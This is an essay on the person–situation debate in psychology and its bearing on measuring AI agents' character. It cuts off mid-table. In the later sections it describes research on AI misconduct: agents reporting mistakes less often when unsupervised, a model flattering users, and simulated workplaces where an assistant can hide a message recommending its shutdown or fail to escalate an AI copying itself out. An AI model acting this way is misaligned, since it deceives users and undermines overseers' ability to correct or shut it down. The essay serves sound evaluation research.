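# Traits, situations and if-then behavioral signatures in measuring the character of AI agents

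## How psychology came to doubt that traits predict behavior

Personality psychology studies what is lasting and distinctive in individual people. Its main concept for most of its history has been the trait, a lasting general tendency, such as honesty or sociability, that is expected to appear across many situations. From the late 1920s onward, a series of studies cast doubt on this concept by finding that people who behaved honestly or sociably in one setting were only slightly more likely than others to do so in another. The resulting dispute, known as the person–situation debate, was most heated in the 1970s and early 1980s. Trait theorists held that general tendencies are real and become visible once one observes enough behavior. Situationists held that behavior depends mostly on circumstances. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda, psychologists at Columbia University, answered that individuals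 differ in stable patterns of response to kinds of situations. For example, one person gets angry when criticized and stays calm when teased, while another does the opposite. They called such a pattern a behavioral signature; a plainer name is an if-then profile.

The same argument applies to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages, rather than only conversing. A run is one complete attempt at a task. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act. Developers or users may also prompt or train the model to take on a character, or persona. A situation, for a person or an agent, is the circumstances in which behavior occurs, including who is watching, what someone has asked for and what the person or agent would gain from a lapse.

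Suppose an agent tells its user about a mistake in one run but glosses over a similar mistake in another. Has its character failed, or was "honest" too coarse a description to begin with? People would tend to call this a failure of character. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives the example of someone who tells friends the truth but consistently lies to parents and teachers, and observes that we would hardly credit such a person with the virtue of honesty. Yet this person is predictable, since anyone who knew the pattern would know when to believe them. Calling them either "honest" or "dishonest" would leave that information out.

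### Hartshorne and May's tests of honesty

The first large body of evidence came from a dispute over schooling. In the 1920s many American schools taught character through lessons in particular virtues, on the theory that honesty learned in the classroom would carry over to the home and the playing field. Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist, set out to examine this theory with money from John D. Rockefeller (Fairchild, 2006). They published their volume on deceit in 1928.

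The researchers gave children chances to deceive and recorded what they did. In one test, pupils took a vocabulary exam. The researchers collected and copied the papers, then handed the originals back at a later session with an answer key so that the pupils could mark their own work. They detected cheating by comparing each paper with its copy to see whether the score had improved. In another test, children had to solve a wooden-block puzzle with their eyes shut. The odds of three successes in a row without looking were 1 in 4,096, so a child who managed it had almost certainly peeped. To test stealing, the researchers gave each pupil a box of puzzles that also held a dime, apparently part of a puzzle the class was not going to use. The pupils returned their boxes to a large receptacle, unaware that the numbers on the boxes matched the seating plan. To test lying, the researchers asked children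 whether they had cheated. Children also had chances to deceive in athletic contests, party games and homework. The study tested 10,865 pupils for about four hours each.

If honesty is a trait, the children who resisted the answer key should mostly have left the dime alone too. Hartshorne and May checked this with correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores go together on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 the scores rise together in perfect step, and at 0 they have no linear relationship. Krahé (1990), in *Situation cognition and coherence in personality*, reports average correlations between their measures of dishonesty of −0.003 to 0.312. Hartshorne and May concluded that the children had no unified trait of honesty. They instead proposed the doctrine of specificity, according to which a child's conduct depends more on the circumstances than on "any mysterious entity residing within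 the child". At a conference in Chicago, May had already drawn the lesson for teachers that habits carry over only between situations that have elements in common.

Hartshorne and May cautioned that they had measured deception only in the types of situations they studied. Some of their other results are hard to reconcile with a strict doctrine of specificity. Fairchild reports that more intelligent children deceived less, and that pupils at progressive schools cheated less than pupils at most conventional ones. These differences would be unlikely if children did not differ at all in their general level of honesty, although more intelligent children also have less to gain from an answer key.

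Gordon Allport, whose 1937 book did much to establish personality psychology, raised two objections that still hold up. One was about what the acts meant to the child. Hartshorne and May grouped lying and stealing together as dishonesty, but a child might lie to escape punishment and never steal because he has plenty of pocket money. If he always behaves that way, the inconsistency comes from the researchers' categories. Decades later the psychologist Daryl Bem, quoted by Krahé, made the same point, writing that a finding of inconsistency reflects "the disagreement between a group of individuals and an investigator" over which behaviors and situations belong together. A test of "honesty" for AI agents that combines a dozen assorted tasks also risks grouping behaviors that don't belong together.

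Allport's other objection was statistical. A correlation across thousands of children can show that they did not keep the same rank order from one test to another, but not whether each child followed a regular pattern of their own. Allport argued that finding this out would require studying children one at a time. Few researchers did so until much later.

### From Newcomb's camp to Mischel's book

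Theodore Newcomb got a similar result in 1929 from records of everyday behavior. He studied extraversion and introversion in 51 boys across 21 situations at a summer camp, using daily records of behavior such as how much of the time a boy talked at meals and how much he worked or played alone. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14, so a boy's behavior in one situation, such as talking at meals, was generally a weak guide to how sociable he was in another. According to Mischel's *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004), the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to leave the study of personality for social psychology.

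Other researchers repeated the exercise for decades and kept finding low correlations. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reviewed this evidence and set off a crisis in the field. Single behaviors in different situations typically correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.3. Except in intelligence, Mischel saw no demonstration that behavior was highly consistent across situations. He concluded, in a sentence that critics and allies still quote, that "the concept of personality traits as broad response dispositions is thus untenable".

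That sentence rejects broad dispositions to respond, meaning tendencies to behave in much the same way more or less wherever a person goes. It leaves room for other lasting differences between people. Most personality psychologists nonetheless took the book as an attack on the existence of personality. Mischel recalled a student bursting into his office to report that a question on a state licensing exam was which psychologist does not believe in personality, and that the correct answer was Mischel. In the 2004 essay, he explained his message as being that psychologists have to include the situation in their description of the person. He added that he would not change the book's conclusions.

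The evidence alarmed psychologists partly because, as Krahé explains, personality is usually defined to include regularity of behavior over time and across situations. Evidence against that regularity therefore threatened the field's subject matter. But psychologists had also been using "trait" in two senses. Some used it to summarize past behavior, so calling someone friendly meant that they had often acted in a friendly way. Others meant an inner disposition that produces friendly acts and allows one to expect more of them. Low correlations matter little if a trait only summarizes the past, but they are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it to predict what a person will do in a new situation. People generally want to make that kind of prediction about an AI agent before they give it access to their files.

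### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

Squaring the correlation between two behaviors gives the share of the variation in one that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. That share is 9% for a correlation of 0.3, the top of the range, and about 2% for Newcomb's 0.14.

A correlation of 0.3 is little help in predicting how an individual child will behave. If a child scores one standard deviation above average for honesty on the exam, the best guess for the party game is 0.3 standard deviations above average. The typical error of such guesses is about 5% smaller than if one guessed the average for every child. With a correlation of 0.14, it is about 1% smaller.

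If we pick two children at random and see which was more honest on the exam, that child will also be the more honest one in the party game about 60% of the time when the correlation between the two situations is 0.3. With a correlation of 0.14, the figure is about 54 or 55%, compared with 50% by chance. Choosing between two AI agents based on one test would be similarly unreliable if agents resembled children in this respect, but whether they do is a separate empirical question.

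These low correlations still have some value. An employer hiring thousands of people can profit from a correlation that is nearly useless for judging one applicant. The figures also concern single acts, which are heavily affected by chance. Correlations rise when researchers average behavior over many occasions, a procedure called aggregation, and trait theorists based their reply on this. But the low correlations do rule out the everyday inference from one observed act to how the person will act in a different setting.

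A low correlation between people's behavior in two situations shows that their ranking changes from one situation to the other. It doesn't measure how strongly situations affect behavior in general, because researchers compute it by ranking people within each situation and comparing the rankings. If everyone cheats more on homework than in the classroom, by the same amount, the ranking and the correlation stay the same.

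### Three meanings of consistency

Much of the quarrel came from using one word for different things, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

Temporal stability is how consistently an individual behaves when the same kind of situation recurs. An agent that admits its coding errors to a supervising engineer in March and again in April is stable in this sense.

Cross-situational consistency is the degree to which individuals keep their rank order on a behavior from one situation to a different one. Hartshorne and May looked for it, and later so did Newcomb. It does not require anyone to behave identically everywhere. If all the agents in a comparison admitted fewer errors when nobody was watching, consistency would still be perfect as long as their ranking from most to least candid stayed the same.

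Profile stability is the correlation between an individual's if-then profile in one sample of occasions and the same individual's profile in another. The profile shows how far the individual stands above or below what is usual in each kind of situation. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) calculated profiles by converting behavior into standard scores within each situation, which removes the situation's effect on everybody. The average height of the profile is the individual's elevation, which corresponds to what a trait score measures. Profile stability concerns the shape, the ups and downs around that average. Mischel and Shoda point out that, on a pure trait account, the shape should be only noise and the average profile stability should be zero. Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright tested that prediction by observing children at a summer camp.

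High temporal stability can coexist with low cross-situational consistency. Mischel and Philip Peake observed conscientious behavior among college students in classrooms, dormitories and libraries, and found that each student behaved similarly in closely similar situations but varied a good deal from one type of situation to another. Philosophical critics of character accept this too. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, allows for "local" traits, such as a tendency to be helpful in one narrowly defined circumstance, and disputes only broad traits that would carry over to different circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* describes the philosopher Gilbert Harman's position in the same terms. A report that an agent is "consistent" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the agent was tested on repeated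 runs of one task or on different tasks.

### Dividing behavior into its parts

A short formula puts all of this in one place. For any individual in any situation,

behavior = overall mean + person effect + situation effect + person-by-situation interaction + noise.

The overall mean is the average across all individuals and situations. The person effect is how much this individual's average differs from the overall mean, and the situation effect is how much this situation's average differs from it. The person-by-situation interaction is how this individual responds to this situation beyond what those two averages explain. Noise is the variation that doesn't repeat when the same individual meets the same kind of situation again.

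The following table uses invented figures. It shows the percentage of runs in which each of two agents reports its mistakes, separately for runs that a person follows as they happen (supervised) and runs that nobody follows (unattended).

| Invented example | Supervised runs | Unattended runs | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Agent B | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Situation's average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

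Both agents average 60%, and so do both situations, so the person and situation effects are all zero. Agent A's rate in unattended runs is 60 + 0 + 0 − 30 = 30, and the other three cells are likewise 30 points above or below 60. If the percentages are true long-run rates, free of noise, the interaction accounts for all the systematic differences in the table.

On average, the two agents are equally candid and supervision makes no difference. But these averages are a poor guide to which agent to leave running overnight, when A reports three in ten of its mistaken runs and B reports nine. Mischel describes a similar pair of people. One is aggressive toward those he has power over and friendly toward those who have power over him, the other is the reverse, and their average aggressiveness is equal.

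The same four numbers can be rearranged to illustrate the other two views. If agent A reported mistakes in 90% of runs both with and without supervision, and agent B in 30% of both, the whole difference would be a person effect, and a trait word would describe it perfectly. If both agents reported mistakes in 90% of supervised runs and 30% of unsupervised ones, the whole difference would be a situation effect, and it would be pointless to ask which agent was more honest. Real data will mix all three patterns, and much of the older debate wrongly assumed that any variation not due to the person must be due to the situation.

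The formula also shows why the low correlations could not settle the matter. Write P for the variance of the person effects (how widely individuals differ in their averages), I for the variance of the interaction and N for the variance of the noise. Suppose, for simplicity, that the parts are independent of one another, that an individual's interaction in one situation is unrelated to that in the next, and that P, I and N are the same in every situation. The situation effect drops out, because it is the same for everybody within a situation. For single observations the three kinds of consistency then come to approximately:

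- cross-situational consistency = P / (P + I + N)
- temporal stability = (P + I) / (P + I + N)
- profile stability = I / (I + N)

Now take two invented populations. They have the same spread of individual averages and differ in what makes up the rest.

| Invented example | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person variance (P) | 20 | 20 |
| Interaction variance (I) | 0 | 40 |
| Noise variance (N) | 80 | 40 |
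| Cross-situational consistency | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Temporal stability | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Profile stability | 0 | 0.50 |

A researcher who measured only cross-situational consistency would find 0.20 in both populations, which is within the range that Mischel reported. In population 1, individuals have modest general tendencies obscured by chance variation, so it is sensible to average that variation out. In population 2, individuals are much more predictable than the correlation suggests, but only to an observer who knows which situation they are in, and averaging over situations discards that information. To tell the populations apart, a researcher has to observe the same individuals at least twice in each kind of situation, which took a summer of close observation with children but can be done with an AI agent by running the task again.

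## The case for traits

Trait theorists answered Mischel by arguing that a single act is a poor sample of how a person generally behaves. Whether a child peeks at an answer key depends partly on honesty, but also on how tired she is, where the teacher is standing and whether she already knows the answers. The psychologist Seymour Epstein made this argument in a 1979 paper subtitled "On predicting most of the people much of the time". He averaged each person's behavior over many occasions and compared the averages. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, summarize his finding that reliability rose in several domains of behavior and feeling as he averaged over more occasions.

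### How averaging raises a correlation

The gain follows from arithmetic. Suppose that people's scores in any one situation have a variance of 1, and that scores in two different situations correlate at r. A share r of the variance then comes from whatever people carry with them from one situation to the next, and the remaining 1 − r comes from everything else. Now average each person over k different situations. What people carry with them is the same every time, so its variance stays at r. The rest pushes a person's score up in one situation and down in another, and in the average its variance shrinks to (1 − r)/k. Two such averages, each over its own k situations, therefore correlate at

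r_k = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Psychologists call this the Spearman-Brown formula. With r = 0.2, a typical figure from the studies that Mischel reviewed, it gives the following.

| Situations in each average | Correlation between averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 0.91 |

So the same children can look almost unpredictable or highly consistent, depending on how much of their behavior goes into each score.

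Averaging mostly improves predictions of other averages. Suppose we compare two people picked at random, and scores follow a bell curve. If we have seen one act from each, the person who was more honest will also be more honest on another occasion about 56% of the time. If we average each person's scores over 20 situations, their ranking will match their ranking over another 20 about 81% of the time. But those averages will correctly predict who is more honest on a single new occasion only about 63% of the time. An average over 20 situations correlates with a single new act at about 0.41, and even perfect knowledge of everyone's long-run average would raise this only to the square root of r, which is 0.45.

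What goes into the average also matters. In the two invented populations described earlier, individuals in population 2 had stable responses to particular situations, while those in population 1 varied only by chance. Averages over 20 different situations correlate at 0.83 in both populations, so we cannot use a high correlation of this kind to distinguish them.

Suppose instead that a researcher measures each agent in 20 supervised runs and 20 unattended ones, and correlates the two averages. In population 1 the correlation is again 0.83. In population 2 it is 0.32, and more runs could not raise it above 0.33, because each agent's response to supervision recurs in every supervised run and so doesn't average out. Epstein's argument holds for averages over a wide sample of situations, but researchers have to test whether averages within one kind of situation carry over to another.

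### A test with 3,512 moments

Ed Diener and Randy Larsen, psychologists at the University of Illinois, gave 42 students watches that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. When the alarm sounded, the students filled in a form about how they felt at that moment and noted their circumstances, such as whether they were alone or in conversation, and working or relaxing. They completed 3,512 reports, about 84 each.

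Diener and Larsen averaged each student's reports within one kind of situation and correlated these averages with the same students' averages in a contrasting kind. From these correlations, they estimated how closely two single moments would have correlated. The table compares moments in conversation with moments spent alone. Its figures include a correction for measurement error, which the researchers estimated by comparing odd days with even days.

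| What students reported | Correlation between averages | Estimated correlation between single moments |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Negative feelings | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Positive feelings | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Being productive | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Being physically active | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Feeling sociable | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Positive and negative feelings fit Epstein's argument well. A student's mood at one moment in company only very weakly predicted their mood at one moment alone, but students who were happier than others on average in company were generally also happier than others when alone.

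How sociable a student usually felt at work did not help predict how sociable the student usually felt at recreation. The correlation between the two averages was 0.01, even though the averages were fairly dependable. Within each kind of situation, a student's average on odd days correlated with the average on even days at about 0.75. Population 2 would produce roughly this pattern, and collecting more moments would not have changed it much. For physical activity, the correlation depended on which situations were compared. It was only 0.15 between company and solitude but 0.54 between work and recreation.

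These are self-ratings of feelings and activity by students who had signed up for a course on life satisfaction, and nobody observed their behavior. A student who habitually circles high numbers would look consistent for that reason alone. Diener and Larsen checked for this by asking the students what they meant by each number and by measuring their wish to make a good impression. Adjusting for both lowered the correlation between the first and second three weeks from 0.79 to 0.76 for positive feelings, so answering habits explain little of the consistency. They also warned that averaging over more occasions almost inevitably raises correlations. A consistency of 0.8 in one study and 0.3 in another may therefore differ only because the studies averaged over different numbers of occasions.

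### Traits as distributions

William Fleeson, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, proposed that a trait is a distribution of behavior. This accounts for the variation between single moments better than treating a trait as one level. In his studies, people carried handheld computers for a few weeks and, several times a day, rated how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and intellectual their current behavior was on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person's ratings on a trait form a histogram, centered where their behavior tends to lie, with a spread that shows how much it varies.

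Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) reports that a typical person's behavior varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages differed from each other. It varied as much as the person's emotions, which people usually think of as passing states. But people's averages were stable from week to week, correlating at about 0.9, which Fleeson places among the highest correlations in psychology. On this account, an extravert is someone who is often quiet but whose average behavior is more outgoing than other people's, week after week.

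Fleeson concluded that situationists were right about momentary behavior, which traits predict poorly, and that trait theorists were right about trends. He later developed this account into Whole Trait Theory, which adds an explanation of the psychological processes that move a person around within the distribution. He also treats the spread itself as a possible personality variable, because some people are reliably more changeable than others.

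Fleeson and Gallagher later found that people's scores on trait questionnaires generally predicted their average level of the corresponding behavior in daily life, according to *How Stable, Really?* (Gori, Dewey and colleagues, 2022). Fleeson also points to a long record of traits predicting outcomes that build up over years, such as marital satisfaction, career success and longevity. A trait theorist would expect this, because traits predict average behavior and a marriage, for example, is the result of thousands of acts.

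People's averages may be stable only because their circumstances are. A student who goes to parties every weekend will score as outgoing in both the first week and the second, even if she is no more inclined to talk than a roommate who spends every weekend alone at the library. Diener and Larsen averaged within each kind of situation before correlating, so differences in how much time students spent alone cannot explain why those who were happier in company were also happier in solitude. Differences in the quality of those situations still might, since some students have kinder friends and nicer rooms.

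This problem is much easier to avoid with AI agents, because a researcher can give every agent the same tasks. Differences between the agents' averages then cannot come from differences in the situations they encounter.

### A propensity as a band

Researchers who study AI use the word propensity for what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a mathematical model of propensities that keeps the central idea of a trait, a single lasting level for each individual. They start from item response theory, a method for scoring tests in which the chance of success on a question depends on the gap between the test taker's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

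P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a sets how steep the curve is. In this formula more ability is always better. Tendencies are different because it is possible to have too much of one. Suppose an agent can take $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15 against $10 and $5. A very cautious agent will take the sure $10, though, and a reckless one will go for the $500. Success therefore requires a level of caution between two limits, b_l and b_u, and the researchers multiply two logistic curves to get a hill:

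P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

They choose A so that the chance of success is 1 in the middle of the band, and steepen the curves for narrow bands so that the chance stays near one half at the limits. If no amount of the tendency is too much, the upper limit goes to infinity and the formula becomes the one for ability.

This matters for the dispute about traits because θ stays the same from question to question while the band changes. In the paper's example, a system that likes red has to pick the pot with more money in it. A slight liking for red is enough to make it choose a red pot with $100 over a blue pot with $101, but not over a blue pot with $200. An observer who recorded only right and wrong answers would see inconsistency, even though one constant preference produced both choices. A trait theorist should therefore expect some variation across situations.

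To estimate θ, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about. A language model, GPT-4.1, read each question against a written rubric and judged where its band lay. The researchers then found the value of θ that made a model's pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. The score therefore pools a model's choices across short written dilemmas, and no agent carries out a task.

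The researchers first tested whether the scores move when they should by prompting twelve models to show each tendency at seven levels, from −3 to +3. For most combinations of model and propensity, the measured level correlated with the prompted one at 0.9 or higher. One exception was Nvidia's Nemotron model, which barely followed prompts to be more or less introverted, with a correlation of 0.12. Without these prompts, the models also differed from one another, and Llama 3.2 was strongly inclined to take risks, with a score of −2.79.

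As a harder test, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which of 360 questions a model would get right, using ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 abilities. Half the questions had no answer in the accompanying text. Adding a rating for ultracrepidarianism improved the classifier's accuracy by a little under 0.02 on average, on a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. The researchers repeated the exercise on six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams, none of them designed with propensities in mind. When they tested the classifier on a benchmark it had not seen in training, ratings for three propensities added 0.019, with gains in 10 of 12 models. When the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, the gain was 0.0015, too small to distinguish from zero.

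These gains are real but small, and they concern correct answers on exams. The added ratings also describe the questions. They show that it helps to know which tendencies a question calls on, but not that a model's own θ predicts its behavior elsewhere. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long, multi-step agent tasks, but leave that for future work.

### Broader batteries

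Four propensities, one of them a taste for red, are too few to describe a character. In October 2026 some of the same researchers published a much larger set in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which provides rubrics and 8,376 multiple-choice items for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, conscientiousness, narcissism, altruism and respect for tradition. In one example from the cooperativeness rubric, an AI surgeon urgently needs a patient's heart rate from an AI anesthesiologist. The anesthesiologist can send it, or withhold it to stay independent, in which case the patient dies. Only a system with a very strong aversion to cooperating would get this wrong.

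Romero and colleagues specified ten contexts for each propensity, such as financial advice and cybersecurity, and had a language model write items for all of them. A score on the battery would therefore average over a fair range of described situations, as Epstein's argument requires. But they measured no AI system with the battery, so there is no evidence yet that its scores predict anything. They did check whether a second language model, reading each finished item, would recover the band that the first had intended. It matched both limits exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level on both for 83.2%. These figures show how similarly the two models read the rubrics, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic items have no ground truth.

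Jihoon Jeong's Model Temperament Index covers far fewer tendencies but scores what models do under changing conditions. Jeong (2026) applied it to ten small language models in *MTI*. The index has four axes. Reactivity is how much a model's output changes when the surroundings change but the task does not. Compliance is how far the model follows instructions that go against its default behavior. Sociality is how much effort it puts into relationships without being asked. Resilience is how well its performance holds up under stress. On each axis, Jeong first checks that the model can do what the test requires, so that a lack of skill is not mistaken for a disposition.

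In the main compliance test, for example, the model states an opinion and a simulated user pushes back over five turns, first with polite disagreement, then with a confident counterclaim, an appeal to authority, emotional pressure and finally a challenge to the model's competence. Jeong records whether and when the model gives way. Some of the ten models never gave way and others always did, so the test separates them clearly.

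A second compliance test asked models to obey formatting rules. Among the nine models with instruction training, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.002, and Jeong concludes that compliance consists of two fully independent parts. Nine models are too few to support that conclusion, because the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.66 and 0.66. In a pilot with four models, all the formatting scores also fell between 0.87 and 0.95, and a test on which models score about equally well cannot correlate much with anything. Still, nothing in these data supports adding the two scores together. A model that always uses the requested bullet points may or may not give in to an insistent user, and a single compliance score would hide the difference. Allport made the same objection to putting lying and stealing under one heading.

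Each axis score is an average over a set of prompts, with the model in a standard setup and randomness in its output switched off. On prediction, Jeong reports that the profiles correspond to the models' behavior in separate games. Evidence from ten models can at most suggest such a link, because the sample is too small to measure its strength precisely.

### When one situation matters most

An average can be highly reliable and still be a bad guide to a particular situation. Anthropic measured how often its model Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear, in conversations where people asked for personal guidance. Simon Willison quotes the results in *31 posts tagged "ai-personality"* (2026). Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sampling more conversations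 would make the 9% figure more precise, but it would still be far below the rate for someone seeking spiritual advice.

A trait theorist can reply that a trait score is for comparing individuals. Perhaps every model flatters people more, and by the same amount, when the subject is spirituality. The model that flatters least overall would then also flatter least about spirituality. Testing this requires comparing several models, and such comparisons give some reason to doubt it. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, scored ten models on 809 measures of helpful and harmful behavior in 48,540 simulated conversations. They found that the rankings changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each measure. Some of these changes may be noise, and some occur because the benchmarks measure different things, from protecting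 privacy to supporting learning. Even so, the model with the best overall score may not be the best one for a teenager.

The trait theorist can also average over a narrower range of situations. If we care about relationships, we can average over many conversations about them, and Epstein's arithmetic still applies. This is sensible, but it gives up part of the original claim, because a model would then have separate scores for relationships, spirituality and medical advice, and a list of such scores is close to an if-then profile.

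The better defense is that people often don't know which situation will matter. A company that deploys an agent for a year of mixed office work cares about the total number of lapses, and the agent's average predicts that total. If the agent meets a situation nobody foresaw, its general record is still the best available guide, even if it identifies the better of two agents only 63% of the time. Diener and Larsen add that there is no reason in advance to expect approaches based on individuals' responses to particular situations to predict single occasions any better, because the same many other influences may swamp them too. A researcher who fitted such a profile in population 1 would be fitting noise, because no stable profile would exist there.

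This defense is weakest when one lapse can outweigh all of an agent's other behavior. If an agent has permission to delete a company's backups, its average conduct over a thousand routine runs is little reassurance unless some of those runs gave it a similar chance to do damage.

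## The case for situations

Situationism is the view that people can usually predict an act better from the situation than from what they know about the individual. To predict whether the agent will delete a company's backups, a situationist would set aside its long record of routine runs and look at what goal its instructions give it, whether anyone reviews its commands, and what other agents around it have just done.

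The formula given earlier makes this claim exact. Keep P, I and N for the variances of the person effects, the interaction and the noise, and write S for the variance of the situation effects. Suppose one observer knows only which agent is acting and guesses that agent's average, while another knows only the situation and guesses the situation's average. If the parts are independent, the average squared errors of their guesses are:

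- knowing only the individual: S + I + N
- knowing only the situation: P + I + N

The second observer does better whenever S is larger than P. The interaction and the noise hurt both equally.

Low correlations between situations are not evidence about S, as explained earlier, but situationists often argued as if they were. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter by the personality psychologist David Funder, breaks their argument into three steps. The first is that personality measures can predict behavior only up to a low limit. The second is that situations therefore matter more than traits. The third is that personality testing is therefore a waste of time and people's everyday judgments of one another are wrong. The second step wrongly credits the situation with everything that traits fail to predict. To support it, researchers have to change the situation and measure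 the effect on behavior.

### Seminary students in a hurry

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, ran an experiment with 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student had to walk to another building to give a short talk. Some were assigned the parable of the Good Samaritan, and the others jobs for seminary graduates. In the parable, two religious men pass a wounded traveler and a foreigner stops to help. An assistant told some students that they were late, some that they were on time and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a shabbily dressed man slumped beside the path.

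Stanford SPARQ's summary of the experiment reports that 63% of the students with time to spare offered help, compared with 45% of those on time and 10% of those who were late. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference. Philosophers have used this result to argue against the idea of robust virtues. A simpler conclusion is that knowing how late a student was helped predict whether he would stop, while measures of his religious outlook did not.

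The percentages come from tiny groups, five of eight students with time to spare and one of ten who were late, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to about 90 points. The finding about the parable is weaker still. Of the students who were going to speak on it, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. A sample of 40 is too small to distinguish that gap from chance or to show that the parable had no effect. *The Good Samaritan Experiment* (2008), a short blog note, therefore advises readers not to rely on the conclusion that it had none, and the forum post *Good Samaritans in experiments* makes the same complaint more forcefully. On a mailing list for psychology teachers, Clark (2012) read the data as an interaction in which the need to hurry canceled the effect of having thought about the parable, but added that the more basic question was whether anyone had replicated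 the study.

At least one finding of the same kind has failed to replicate. Psychologists had reported that people who had just found a dime were more likely to help a stranger. FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this work, in which people who found a dime mailed an apparently lost letter no more often than people who did not.

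### Putting situations on the same scale

Situationists had dismissed traits because their correlations with behavior seldom exceeded 0.3 or 0.4. In 1983 Funder and Daniel Ozer put the famous situation effects on the same scale by using the original data of several classic experiments to convert the results into correlations. W. W. Norton prints the correlations as follows.

| What the experimenters varied | What they measured | Correlation |
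|---|---|---|
| Payment for saying something one does not believe | Change of attitude | −0.36 |
| Hurry | Helping | −0.39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping | −0.38 |
| Isolation of the victim | Obedience | 0.42 |
| Closeness of the authority figure | Obedience | 0.36 |

The last two rows come from Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants gave what they believed were electric shocks to another person on an experimenter's orders. These are among the most famous results in social psychology, but their effects are no larger than the coefficients that situationists had thought too small to matter. A later review of the whole literature put the average situation effect lower, at 0.21, or about 4% of the variation in behavior.

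The drop from 63% to 10% amounts to a correlation of only −0.39, partly because more than half of the seminarians were in the middle group, which adds little to the correlation. If Darley and Batson had left that group out, the correlation would have been about −0.55. The size of such a correlation therefore depends on how far apart the experimenter sets the conditions and how many people are in each.

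Hurry is only one feature of a situation, just as sociability is only one feature of a person, so Funder and Ozer's comparison of single features doesn't measure the full effect of situations (S) or of persons (P). It does show that small correlations are not a good reason to dismiss traits, because anyone who dismisses traits for correlating with behavior at 0.4 has to dismiss Milgram's findings by the same standard.

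### Strong and weak situations

Nearly everyone stops at a red traffic light, but at a yellow light daring people speed up and cautious people brake. Psychologists call the red light a strong situation and the yellow light a weak one, an idea that owes much to Mischel. In his account, a situation is strong when everyone interprets it the same way, expects the same response to be appropriate, has enough incentive to give that response and is able to give it. When the cues are ambiguous, people rely on their own interpretations, so the differences between them show in their behavior.

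Later researchers divided the strength of a situation into four parts: how clear the cues are, whether they agree with one another, how much the situation limits a person's freedom to act, and how much depends on the outcome. A study of occupations found that conscientiousness predicted job performance better where people had more leeway, which fits the idea that traits predict behavior less well in strong situations. But critics say psychologists too often assume this idea instead of testing it.

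Part of the principle follows from arithmetic when an act is something an individual either does or doesn't do. If a proportion p of individuals does it, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them do it but only about 0.06 when 94% do. A strong situation therefore leaves little variation for any trait to explain. A researcher who tested agents only under tight permissions and explicit rules might find that they all behave alike, and learn little about what they would do with vaguer instructions.

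### Twelve features of an agent's situation

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is the most systematic test of situation effects on AI. The researchers built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could engage in unsanctioned behavior, meaning actions that violate norms or human intentions. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, the model reviews security alerts and can fail to escalate one about an AI copying itself out of the company's systems. The researchers varied 12 features of these settings independently and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models made by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

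They then fitted a model of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

where p is the chance of unsanctioned behavior, b is a starting level for each combination of model and workplace, and each c is the contribution of one feature. Effects on this scale are ratios of odds. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises a rate of 1% to about 1.5%, and a rate of 20% to about 27%.

| Feature | What the researchers varied | Effect on unsanctioned behavior |
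|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the prompt gives the AI a goal | Up, odds ratio of roughly 1.5 |
| Goal conflict | Whether the humans' aims differ from the AI's | Up, odds ratio of roughly 1.5 |
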